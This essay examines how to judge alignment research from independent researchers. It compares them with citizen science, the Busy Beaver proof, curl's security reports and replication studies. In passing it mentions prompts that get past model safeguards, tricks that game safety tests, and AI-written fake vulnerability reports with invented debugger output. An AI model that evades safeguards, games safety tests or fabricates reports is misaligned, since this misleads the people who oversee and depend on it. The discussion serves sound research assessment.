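# Assessing and integrating alignment research from outside labs and universities

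## Who does alignment research outside labs and universities?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims people intend for them and do not cause harm by pursuing something else. Alignment research ranges from mathematical theories of what an agent is to experiments on language models now in use.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ people to do alignment research, as do universities and a few government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Work by these employees is institutional research. Outside research is work by people who were not employed by an AI developer or university to do it.

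Alignment researchers outside labs and universities range from individuals funded by grants to nonprofits with paid staff. John Wentworth, for example, left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first research grant about a year later. His *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) describes making about $90,000 a year, pursuing his own research agenda, and posting most of his results on a web forum. The nonprofits include METR, which tests what the most advanced models can do. Volunteer groups fall somewhere between, as do the fellows of training programmes like MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Work by individuals and small groups is the hardest to judge because, unlike METR, a first-time author may have no earlier publications for a reader to look up.

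Outside work can be hard to separate from institutional work, because lab staff often mentor fellows and write papers with them. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Fellowship for external researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Anthropic has a similar programme that gives independent researchers funding, mentorship and compute (processing time for experiments on large models), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). By the definition above, fellows are outside researchers if the company has not hired them, even though it chose them and pays for their work. Wentworth was stricter, and thought that a self-employed person working under a mentor was independent only in the technical sense.

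Academics and lab employees post on the same forums as independent researchers, so a forum post is not necessarily outside research. The label "outside" refers to who employed the author, so a reader has to find out separately who supervised the work and who commented on it before it appeared.

### How many people, how many papers

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the field's writing as of early 2022, including 707 papers from arXiv, the public server where most machine-learning researchers post their papers, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. Forum posts usually had a single author or a team of fewer than five, while a few arXiv papers had more than sixty authors. Theory tended to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. One of the five most prolific writers on the theoretical foundations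 of alignment published under the pseudonym "Diffractor".

The three-to-one ratio of posts to papers is a poor guide to the relative size of the two venues. Kirchner and colleagues compiled the arXiv set from existing bibliographies and their own additions, and noticed that papers seemed to become scarce after 2019. Suspecting a gap in their collection, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and used it to flag 4,621 in arXiv's main AI section. The classifier was fairly rough, so that figure probably includes much unrelated work. Neither total is broken down by authors' employer.

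Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the number of AI safety researchers. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated that there were 277 full-time technical researchers, with a range from 99 to 558. He categorised 80 of the 277 as "Other", meaning people active on the Alignment Forum who worked at none of the listed organisations. This category combined independent researchers with programme fellows and master's and PhD students.

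His second count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), came to an estimated 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active organisations. It has no "Other" row, so people without an organisation appear only if McAleese listed them separately, as he did Stephen Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. The 2025 figure therefore omits most unaffiliated individuals.

McAleese's count gives some idea of the organised part of outside research. Sorting its rows by employer gives roughly 90 people at AI developers, 50 at government bodies, 135 at universities and about 330, more than half, at nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes. These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published output, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". Commenters found his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly low. Another commenter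 noticed that his estimates for past years had all risen between the two counts and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low, though McAleese attributed part of the rise to a change in his growth model.

More recent tallies count papers rather than people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to partway through 2026, and classed 2,328 as AI safety. MATS led 48 of them, more than any other organisation the project tracked. Google DeepMind led 42 but appears in the author lists or affiliations of 107. The counting rules favour MATS, because a fellowship counts as the lead even if it is mentioned only in the acknowledgments, whereas a company counts only when its own people lead the paper. The tally also omits preprints,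 workshop papers and blog posts, the only forms in which a lot of outside work is published.

A database from March 2026 has a similar gap. A former quantitative trader, about a month into the field, built it with Anthropic's model Claude and described it in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026). The database holds close to 4,000 papers, but he found them by following citations, which rarely lead to forum posts. The 80 from 2022, which includes students, is still the only figure in any of these counts for people with no organisation.

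### From grant to publication

A typical piece of outside research begins with a grant or a fellowship. Wentworth's main funder was the Long-Term Future Fund. His application took about a day to write, and the fund's decisions took about a month. He summarised one fund manager's view that applicants need an application that shows a real grasp of the alignment problem, a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing that shows the same grasp. He expected most newcomers to rely on public writing, in which case they would publish their first forum posts before receiving any money.

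Funding has grown since then, and much of it comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. Recipients include individuals as well as nonprofits and universities. The UK government's AI Security Institute also set up a fund, *The Alignment Project*, with grants of up to £1 million, and OpenAI added $7.5 million to it in February 2026. The fund has closed to applications. Fellowships are the other way into the field, but they are competitive, and Transformer compares the admission rate at MATS with Harvard's.

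The results usually appear first on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, philosophy and AI, or on the more selective Alignment Forum. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs both. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and replaced an earlier site for theoretical work. The two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum is also on LessWrong.

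The Alignment Forum had only 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment for a living is not enough to qualify for membership; an invitation is likely only after several members are excited about a person's work. Under the Forum's rules, a non-member's submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and within three days the Forum accepts it or rejects it with at least a sentence of explanation.

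In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* (2021), an academic who had co-written a post on the Forum complained that three membership applications had gone unanswered and that they could not reply to comments on the post. An administrator apologised for the commenting problem, which was a bug, and explained that the site treats applications as information for future rounds of invitations. The administrator added that members are more like curators than authors, and that most people with posts on the Forum are not members. Almost all the researchers consulted at the start had said they would not take part in an open forum. The academic was not fully persuaded, because they had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Forum.

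A post appears on the Alignment Forum because a member or an administrator thought it worth other researchers' time. This is screening, a quick decision about whether a piece gets expert attention at all. In peer review, by contrast, other researchers assess the work itself, usually to help an editor or a conference decide whether to publish it. The Forum's guide calls its voting system "peer review", in quotation marks, but people can upvote a post without checking the work.

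Some authors later write up their work as a preprint, a paper made public before or without formal peer review. They usually post it on arXiv, which has entry rules but does not organise reviews. Fewer submit to a conference, where reviewers reject 70 to 80% of papers. Many pieces are only ever posted on the forum. When David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, some told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others did not know how to write such papers. People who survey the field have adapted. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), for example, drew on every Alignment Forum post as well as the arXiv papers.

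### What people gain and lose by working outside

Speed is part of the attraction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take around three months, a very long time in this field. Freedom to choose a topic also matters, perhaps more for theorists. Wentworth, who recommended working this way and had enjoyed it himself, argued that nobody yet knows how to frame the alignment problem, so the field needs people who aren't tied to an existing agenda.

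An outside author also needs no employer's permission to publish. An unnamed former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. This is one person's account of one company, but Transformer also reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began to tighten their control over what staff could publish in about 2022.

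Outside researchers have to satisfy funders instead. Among the conference papers in the 2026 tally, 120 credit Open Philanthropy and 10 credit the next most common philanthropic funder. A researcher whose topic does not interest Open Philanthropy may have few other places to ask for money.

Independent researchers are most clearly disadvantaged in their access to frontier models, the most capable current systems, and to the computing power needed to work on them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced the $7.5 million grant, says such work is often difficult for them. The trader who built the paper database says each MATS fellow gets $12,000 in compute. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors. Working at a lab does not fully solve the problem, since some lab employees report having little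 more access than academics do.

Independent researchers also lack colleagues. Wentworth warned that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes so much work. He advised newcomers to write to people directly and ask for feedback. Building contacts takes a long time, especially far from the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger's application meant vetting "a random person from the internet", while an acquaintance was much easier to take on. Critics call the field insular for reasons like this.

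Outside authors also cannot count on a review. A conference assigns reviewers to each eligible submission, but a forum post may attract several careful comments or none. The founders of a planned alignment journal describe the field's peer review as fragmented, with significant gaps (*An Alignment Journal*, 2026).

### Two ways of getting it wrong

Suppose an unknown author posts a method for detecting when a language model is lying by reading the model's internal activity. The author reports 95% accuracy. To check this, a stranger needs the text and also artifacts such as code, test questions, prompts, model weights and logs. In theoretical work, formal proofs are artifacts too.

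With the artifacts, the stranger can attempt a reproduction, which means running the author's code on the author's data to see whether the result is 95% again. A replication is a more demanding test of the same claim, using new questions, a fresh implementation or a different model. A result can be reproduced but fail to replicate. For example, if the false statements in the author's test set were longer than the true ones, the method might have learned only to measure length, and rerunning the code would still give 95%.

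Nobody can check every post this way, so readers have to decide which ones to take seriously. A company might ignore sound work and keep using a test for deception that an outsider has already shown to be broken, or it might rely on unsound work and use the lie detector even though it doesn't detect lies.

How often each error happens depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be sound. In an invented example, 30 of 100 posts are sound, and a reader's quick check passes 80% of the sound posts and 20% of the rest. The reader accepts 24 sound posts and 14 unsound ones, so about 63% of the accepted posts are sound, and 6 sound posts are missed. If only 10 of the 100 are sound, the same check passes 8 sound posts and 18 unsound ones, and the share falls to 31%. A stricter check would keep out more of the unsound posts, but unless it was also better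 at telling the two apart, it would reject more of the sound ones.

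## How reliable is outside research in other fields?

The base rates in that example were invented. Fields where people have checked a lot of outsiders' work can give some idea of real ones. Ecologists have compared volunteers' observations with professionals'. A group of mostly non-academics has settled a mathematical problem that had been open for decades, with a proof that a computer can check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program, have judged well over a thousand reports of security flaws, mostly from strangers.

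The volunteers and the mathematicians mostly did well. Most of the security reports did not describe a real vulnerability, and in 2025 fewer than one in twenty did. The difference seems to have more to do with what the outsiders claimed, and how easily someone else could check it, than with who they were.

### Volunteers who collect data

In citizen science, members of the public do part of a study's work, usually collecting data. *The academic impact of Open Science* (Klebel, Traag and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 485 studies of open research practices, 129 of them on citizen science. More than two-thirds of those 129 came from ecology or environmental research, where volunteers typically record which plants and animals they see and how many.

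Seventy-eight of the studies dealt with data quality. In 46 of them (59%), the volunteers' data were at least as good as professionals'. The results were neutral or mixed in 24 (31%), and the volunteers did worse in 8 (10%).

The 59% is not the chance that a given set of volunteer data is sound. Klebel and colleagues mapped the literature without weighing the studies against each other. Researchers also have no agreed standard for "good enough", and the same data may be adequate for one purpose but not for another. More seriously, projects that publish an accuracy study are probably better than average, because many were testing accuracy from the start and put a lot of effort into training. One survey in the review found that only 12% of projects had contributed data to a peer-reviewed article, and the quality of the other projects' data is largely unknown.

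Many of these studies also have a bias in the other direction, against the volunteers, because they treat the professionals' data as the truth. When a professional makes a mistake and a volunteer doesn't, the volunteer is marked wrong. Professionals do make mistakes, and academic studies often fail to replicate.

Volunteers' errors tend to follow patterns. Some volunteers misidentify species or miscount animals. In some projects they report too many common or likeable species, and in others too many rare ones, possibly because rare animals are more exciting to see. Training and a fixed data collection protocol seem to make the most difference. According to several studies in the review, the design of a project matters more than whether volunteers carried it out. Volunteers therefore do best at tasks where the criteria for a correct record can be written down in advance, and less well where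 they have to judge something they have feelings about.

An Australian rabbit survey went wrong even though the task was simple and the volunteers had instructions, videos and an app. In March 2017, government agencies began releasing K5, a strain of a virus that kills rabbits, and asked land managers and local groups to help. *The impact of RHDV-K5 on rabbit populations in Australia* (Cox, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Volunteers released the virus on their own sites and were supposed to count rabbits by spotlight on three nights beforehand and three nights about a month later. Professional ecologists made similar counts at 22 paired sites and released the virus at only one site in each pair.

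Rabbit numbers fell at 204 of the 219 volunteer sites with complete records, by an average of 34% a month. At the professional sites, they hardly changed on average, with or without the virus. Cox and colleagues compared monthly growth rates (each month's population divided by the previous month's), allowing for the different gaps between counts. They estimated that the rate was 32% lower at the volunteer sites than at the professional ones, with a 95% interval from 23 to 40%.

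On average, the volunteers seem to have spotted rabbits about as well as the professionals did. Because everyone counted on several nights, Cox and colleagues could estimate the share of rabbits each observer saw. It averaged about 45% in both groups, though it varied much more among the volunteers. Expectation bias is a likelier explanation than poor spotting. Someone who has just released a rabbit-killing virus expects to see fewer rabbits, and may count or report fewer. Also, only 30% of the 738 selected sites produced complete records. If people who saw no change were less likely to send in a second count, the remaining records would exaggerate the fall.

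The organisers could have tested for this by giving some volunteers vials without the virus for comparison. They decided against it because they thought people would lose trust in the agencies if they found out.

The professional counts may also be wrong. A second rabbit virus had reached every professional site before the release, and Cox and colleagues attribute an average 60% fall in rabbit numbers to it. Volunteers with no rabbits left had dropped out, so the second virus may have largely missed the volunteer sites that remained. Twenty-two sites may also have been too few to show an effect. Cox and colleagues could not determine which counts were right, and Klebel and colleagues list the study as neutral or mixed. The main fault was in the design, which was the professionals' responsibility.

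### The Busy Beaver Challenge

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves along an endless tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Some machines eventually halt, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver value S(5) is the largest number of steps that any five-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting when it starts on a blank tape.

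In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, so S(5) had to be at least that large. It was much harder to show that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. A machine that is still running after 47,176,870 steps might halt later, so someone has to prove that it never will, and no method can do this for every machine. Allen Brady, who had published the proof for four-state machines in 1983, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

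Tristan Stérin launched the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 as a website and chat server that anyone could join. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 400 people have exchanged some 135,000 messages there. Most contributors had no academic affiliation and worked in software or were students. Some were anonymous, and most had never met one another.

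There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the rules of a five-state machine. Many of these machines differ only in rules they never reach or in the names of their states, and leaving out the duplicates cut the list to 181,385,789. Contributors then wrote "deciders", programs that each determine whether the machines in a large family halt. A simple decider might check whether a machine returns to exactly the same state, position and tape as before, because it would then repeat itself forever. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed their own proofs. One of them falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

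One bug in a decider could misclassify a vast number of machines, so the group had two rules:

- An independent contributor had to reproduce every algorithm at least once and get matching results.
- Every algorithm needed a written proof that it was correct, in ordinary mathematical prose.

These rules catch different mistakes. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, so a second implementation should expose errors in the code. But if the idea behind the algorithm is wrong, both versions will give the same wrong answer. A written proof checks the idea but can't reveal a typing error in the program. Two earlier attempts at S(5), by Georgi Georgiev and Joachim Hertel, had been difficult for others to verify.

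In spring 2024 a contributor with the handle mxdys released a proof in Coq, which made both rules obsolete. Coq, since renamed Rocq, is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. Coq also generated the list of machines and ran the deciders, after checking proofs that the deciders were correct. The group had thought this impractical. The proof is about 27,000 lines long, plus another 10,000 or so imported from a fellow contributor's project. It combined two years of the group's work with much that was new.

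Readers can accept the result without knowing who mxdys is. A reader who trusts Coq only has to check the statement of the theorem and its definitions, which fill a 121-line file. Running the whole proof takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Coq experts later joined the group to review the proof, partly to rule out that it exploited a bug in Coq.

Readers had to take more of Brady's proof for four states on trust. His programs left some machines undecided, and he went through printouts of their behaviour until he had established "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. About four decades later, the Coq proof confirmed that he was right.

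S(5) is a single success that is well known because the proof worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often amateur attempts at other open problems fail. The problem was also unusually easy to divide up, because it consisted of millions of separate yes-or-no questions. A newcomer could settle a few of them without understanding the rest, and everyone could see how many were left. The same approach has worked elsewhere. Soon after the S(5) announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao started a project to prove or disprove about 22 million implications in algebra. It used the proof assistant Lean from the beginning, attracted more than 50 contributors and finished within months.

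### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a great deal of other software has it built in. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. Stenberg (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and curl's security team decides whether it is real.

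Stenberg writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that most reports come from people who have never submitted anything to the project before, and that many use pseudonyms. He usually doesn't know their age, experience or employer, and thinks none of it matters. Some may well work for universities or AI developers, so the reports are a record of strangers' work, not strictly of outside research.

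For years, the curl team confirmed about 15% of the security reports it received, including 73 of the 477 in Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. The rate fell below 5% in 2025 (Stenberg, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026) but had recovered by April 2026 (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) |
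| From April 2019, when the bounty began, to a later count | 477 | 73 (15%) |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

A report that the team does not confirm can still be useful. Of the first 415 reports to the bounty programme, 64 were vulnerabilities and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, so about a third of the reports were useful.

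Whether a bug is a vulnerability is also partly a matter of judgement. In 2022 someone reported that a malicious server could make curl loop endlessly. Stenberg and the reporter agreed that this was a bug but disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. Stenberg decided it was not, because it seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers.

In another case, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes about the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The bug affected only web addresses that begin with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow. MITRE took more than four months to agree with the curl team. The confirmed rate therefore depends on how strictly the team defines a vulnerability as well as on the quality of the reports, and Stenberg has since said he intends to reject more reports of flaws that can't hurt real users.

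#### The collapse in 2025

The bounty programme paid from about $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. By mid-2025, about 20% of submissions were language-model text that the sender had not checked, which Stenberg (2025) called "AI slop" in *Death by a thousand slops*. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other senders, but less visibly.

The programme kept confirming vulnerabilities at close to its long-run average of about one a month, with the total rising from 81 in July 2025 to 87 in late January 2026. The share of reports that were confirmed seems to have fallen mostly because the number of bad reports grew.

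Three or four of the seven people on the security team each spent half an hour to three hours on each of those reports, though some had only about three hours a week for curl. More convincing false reports took longer to reject. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 about HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included setup instructions, a demonstration and debugger output, but the function it described did not exist in curl and the debugging session was fake.

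Proposed changes to curl's code caused much less trouble than vulnerability reports, even though other projects were getting plenty of bad ones. About 200 automated jobs test and scan each proposed change, and no maintainer has to look at it until they all pass. The jobs reject broken code without using any human time, though a change that passes may still be a bad idea. Vulnerability reports had no equivalent check. Each report made a claim in prose about existing code, and a person had to read the code to find out whether the claim was true. Stenberg now asks reporters to include a script that triggers the flaw (a reproducer) and preferably a fix.

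#### The recovery in 2026

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. At the same time it moved them from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub, where the project keeps its code. GitHub turned out to be a poor fit. Among other problems, it sent the full text of confidential reports by email and gave the team no way to publish the ones it had rejected. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

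It is unclear how much the money mattered. Stenberg suspected it was a large part of the problem, but HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable projects that also paid, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Someone at a talk he gave in early 2026 said their project had never offered a bounty yet had seen a 600% increase in such reports. In his weekly email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that submissions had gone down but AI slop was already arriving at the new address.

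The quality of the reports then improved. In March and April, 15 to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and a larger share of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Almost all of the reports involved AI. The confirmed rate was three times that of 2025 and the volume had doubled, so curl was receiving roughly six times as many genuine vulnerability reports.

The end of the bounty may have helped, but better AI tools are probably the main reason. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, but changes to curl's rules could hardly explain the trend in other projects.

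Later figures are mostly counts of vulnerabilities. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and was so overworked that it refused all reports throughout July. curl had published 188 vulnerabilities by early May and 215 with its September release, and Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more for October. That makes 49 in about five months, compared with 87 from the bounty programme in almost seven years. Without matching totals for all reports received, we can't tell whether the confirmed rate has since fallen.

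The curl team put work from an AI company through the same process. In May someone with access to Anthropic's model Mythos used it to scan curl and sent the team five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one. Of the others, three described documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to compare usefully with the 15 to 16% for all reports. In September an Anthropic employee reported one of the most serious flaws in years, with a complete environment for reproducing it, and the team confirmed it within hours.

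Good reports also take up the team's time. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post less serious reports in public, partly so that others can help assess them.

### What carries over to alignment

The successful projects made narrow claims, such as that a particular machine never halts or that a particular input makes curl crash. Other people could check each claim easily, without knowing anything about its author. Repetition helped where no single check was decisive. The Busy Beaver group used second implementations, and even in the rabbit survey, repeated counts let Cox and colleagues rule out poor spotting as the explanation.

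Citizen science is probably the weakest guide to outside alignment research, because volunteers usually carry out a task that professionals have designed. An independent alignment researcher also chooses the question, designs the test and interprets the results. The 46 favourable studies provide no evidence about how well outsiders do those things.

They are more relevant to the parts of alignment research that consist of a fixed task, such as reading a model's answers and marking which ones are deceptive. With training and a clear protocol, outsiders could plausibly do this as well as lab employees. The danger, as in the rabbit survey, is that a person who has built a lie detector wants it to work and may resolve doubtful cases in its favour. This is much easier to guard against with transcripts than with rabbits, because the author can hide the detector's output from whoever does the marking,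 without deceiving anyone.

Proof assistants are as useful for theorems about AI as for theorems about Turing machines. If an unknown author posts a theorem with a formal proof, readers can be confident that the conclusion follows from the definitions. That was enough to settle the value of S(5), because everyone agreed on what it means for a machine to halt. People don't agree on what it means for an AI system to be an agent or to be honest, so someone still has to judge whether the theorem's definition fits the systems people care about. Most of the disagreement may be about that, and a formal proof would at least let reviewers spend their time on the definitions.

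The closest match to a curl report is a counterexample, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a trick that produces a good score on a safety test. Anyone with access to the model can try it. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the check may take a few hundred attempts instead of one, but it still takes little effort. As with the addresses that begin with a dot, the check shows that the problem exists but not how much it matters.

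Many of the most important claims in alignment cannot be settled by a script today. For example, an author might argue that a training method makes models honest in situations nobody has tested, or that it will keep working with much more capable models. A reader can rerun the author's experiments, but those only cover the situations that were tested. Experts have to read the argument and judge it for themselves. This puts them in much the same position as curl's security team in 2025, which had to spend hours on each submission and had no quick way to reject the bad ones.

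For this reason, neither the 59% from citizen science nor the 15% from curl would be a sensible base rate for alignment posts. Curl's record is more useful as a warning that base rates can change quickly. Most reporters were strangers throughout, yet the share of good reports fell by about two-thirds and then recovered, all within about 15 months. Anyone who decided in 2025 to ignore AI-assisted reports would have been right about most of them at the time, but by the following spring would have been missing nearly all of the project's real vulnerabilities.

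Alignment forums could go through the same collapse, since AI has made plausible posts as easy to produce as plausible vulnerability reports. The recovery may be harder to repeat. Someone who uses AI to look for flaws in curl can run curl to confirm a flaw before reporting it. A prompt meant to get past a safeguard can be tested the same way, but a claim about models that nobody has built yet can't, so better tools may improve the checkable part of outside alignment research much sooner than the rest.

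## How reliable is institutional research, and what does affiliation show?

Curl's usual confirmed rate of about 15% is hard to judge without a similar figure for professional researchers, though it sounds low. Machine learning has little data of this kind. The position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) relies partly on anecdote because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques of published work is scarce. The social sciences have much better data. Large teams there have repeated hundreds of published studies, and roughly half of the findings replicated.

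### Repeating published studies

The best-known project is the Open Science Collaboration, whose 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Nosek, Aarts and colleagues, 2015) reports that each team used the original materials where it could, consulted the original authors and publicly registered its plan beforehand. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. If these effects were all real and as large as reported, the new samples were big enough to detect about 89 of them. Only 35 (36%) appeared again, and the average effect was half its original size.

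In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments published from 2010 to 2015 in two of the most prestigious journals in science. They got the original result in 13 cases (62%), and the average effect was about half the published size. Even for the findings that seemed to be real, the true effect was about 71% of the published size.

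In the newest and broadest project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. The result held for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counted once. In about 10% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern. They drew 1,500 eligible papers at random but completed replications for only 164, partly because some studies were impractical to repeat, so the rate for all 1,500 could be different.

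Inexperienced replicators don't seem to be the main reason for the failed replications. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) collected 176 replications by students on a graduate methods course, of which 49% succeeded. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* analyzed 100 replications of five studies and found that the replicators' publication records did not predict the size of the effects they obtained. These results are encouraging for outside researchers who want to check other people's work.

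A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The replication may be wrong, or the two studies may differ in some way that nobody thought important. But much of the shrinkage in effect sizes probably comes from selective publication. If journals mostly print significant results, a small study is more likely to be published when chance has inflated its effect, and chance is unlikely to inflate the replication's effect as much. Tyner and colleagues examined all the outcomes in 200 papers and found that about 90% were significant.

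In the Open Science Collaboration's sample, findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of data at least that extreme when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. Of the findings with p-values below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with p-values above 0.04. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did.

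These rates are not directly comparable with curl's 15%, because curl's figure covers everything strangers sent in, while these studies had already passed peer review, often at well-known journals. The rate for all the manuscripts those journals received would probably be lower. It is also unclear how well the rates transfer to AI. An experiment on a language model is often easy to repeat thousands of times, so small samples should be less of a problem than in psychology. But it is just as easy to try several versions of an experiment and report the one that worked.

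### What counts as replicating

The replication rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. Suppose a study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.40 between two traits, and a replication with 400 people finds 0.15. With these invented numbers, three reasonable tests disagree:

- The new correlation is statistically significant and in the same direction, so by the usual test the finding replicated.
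- The replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with its data, runs from about 0.05 to 0.24. The original 0.40 lies outside it, so by this test the finding failed.
- The original study was so small that its own interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.61, which just includes 0.15. By this test it replicated after all.

Nosek and colleagues measured replication success in several ways. The rate was 36% by statistical significance, 47% by whether the replication's interval contained the original effect, a little under 40% by the replicators' judgment, and about 70% by pooling the old and new data. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures to the papers they studied and got rates from 29% to 75%. Pooling again gave the highest rate, which is unsurprising because a pooled estimate includes the original result and may share its exaggeration.

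The right measure of replication depends on how a reader wants to use the finding. If a lie detector scored 95% in the original paper and 65% in a large replication, where guessing would score 50%, the finding has replicated in the sense that the detector beats chance, but the detector is too inaccurate to use for deciding whether a model is safe.

### Would a second committee agree?

Peer review lets through many findings that do not replicate. NeurIPS, one of the three main machine-learning conferences, has also twice tested whether two sets of reviewers would make the same decision on the same paper.

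In 2014 the programme chairs of the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (26%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 accepted by both.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. They agreed even less about the best work. One picked 29 papers for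 special presentations and the other 25, with only three on both lists.

Much of the disagreement between reviewers seems to be honest difference of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the reviewers' shared view of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency, and a remainder that was the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After removing leniency, they found that the shared view and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores.

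Cortes and Lawrence also looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did correlate with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of influence and a worse one of correctness, so this is weak evidence about whether the accepted papers were right.

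In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a "fatal flaw". NeurIPS rejected only four papers under that exception, and the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two more. Most of the 203 disagreements were therefore probably about how new, important or convincing a paper was, which makes a NeurIPS rejection poor evidence that a paper is wrong. Neither experiment tested how many errors both committees missed, so acceptance may not be much better evidence that a paper is right.

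More recently, Huang (2026) modeled the public review scores at ICLR, another of the three conferences. *The Review Lottery* estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Huang is an independent researcher, and the paper includes the kind of check that helps a reader trust an unknown author. Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and reported that it underestimated disagreement, predicting 22% when the real committees had disagreed on 27% of the papers that stayed in the process.

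Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) are more pessimistic in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. They simulated a conference that accepts papers based only on first-round scores, then reran it with new reviewers. At the 2023 conference's level of noise, the new reviewers accepted 56% of the papers that the first reviewers had accepted. For the 2027 conference, whose first reviews are already public, the figure is 47%, compared with 32% for random selection. The biggest drop came in the last year, as submissions more than doubled to about 40,000 and ICLR moved to a coarser scoring scale with fewer reviews per paper.

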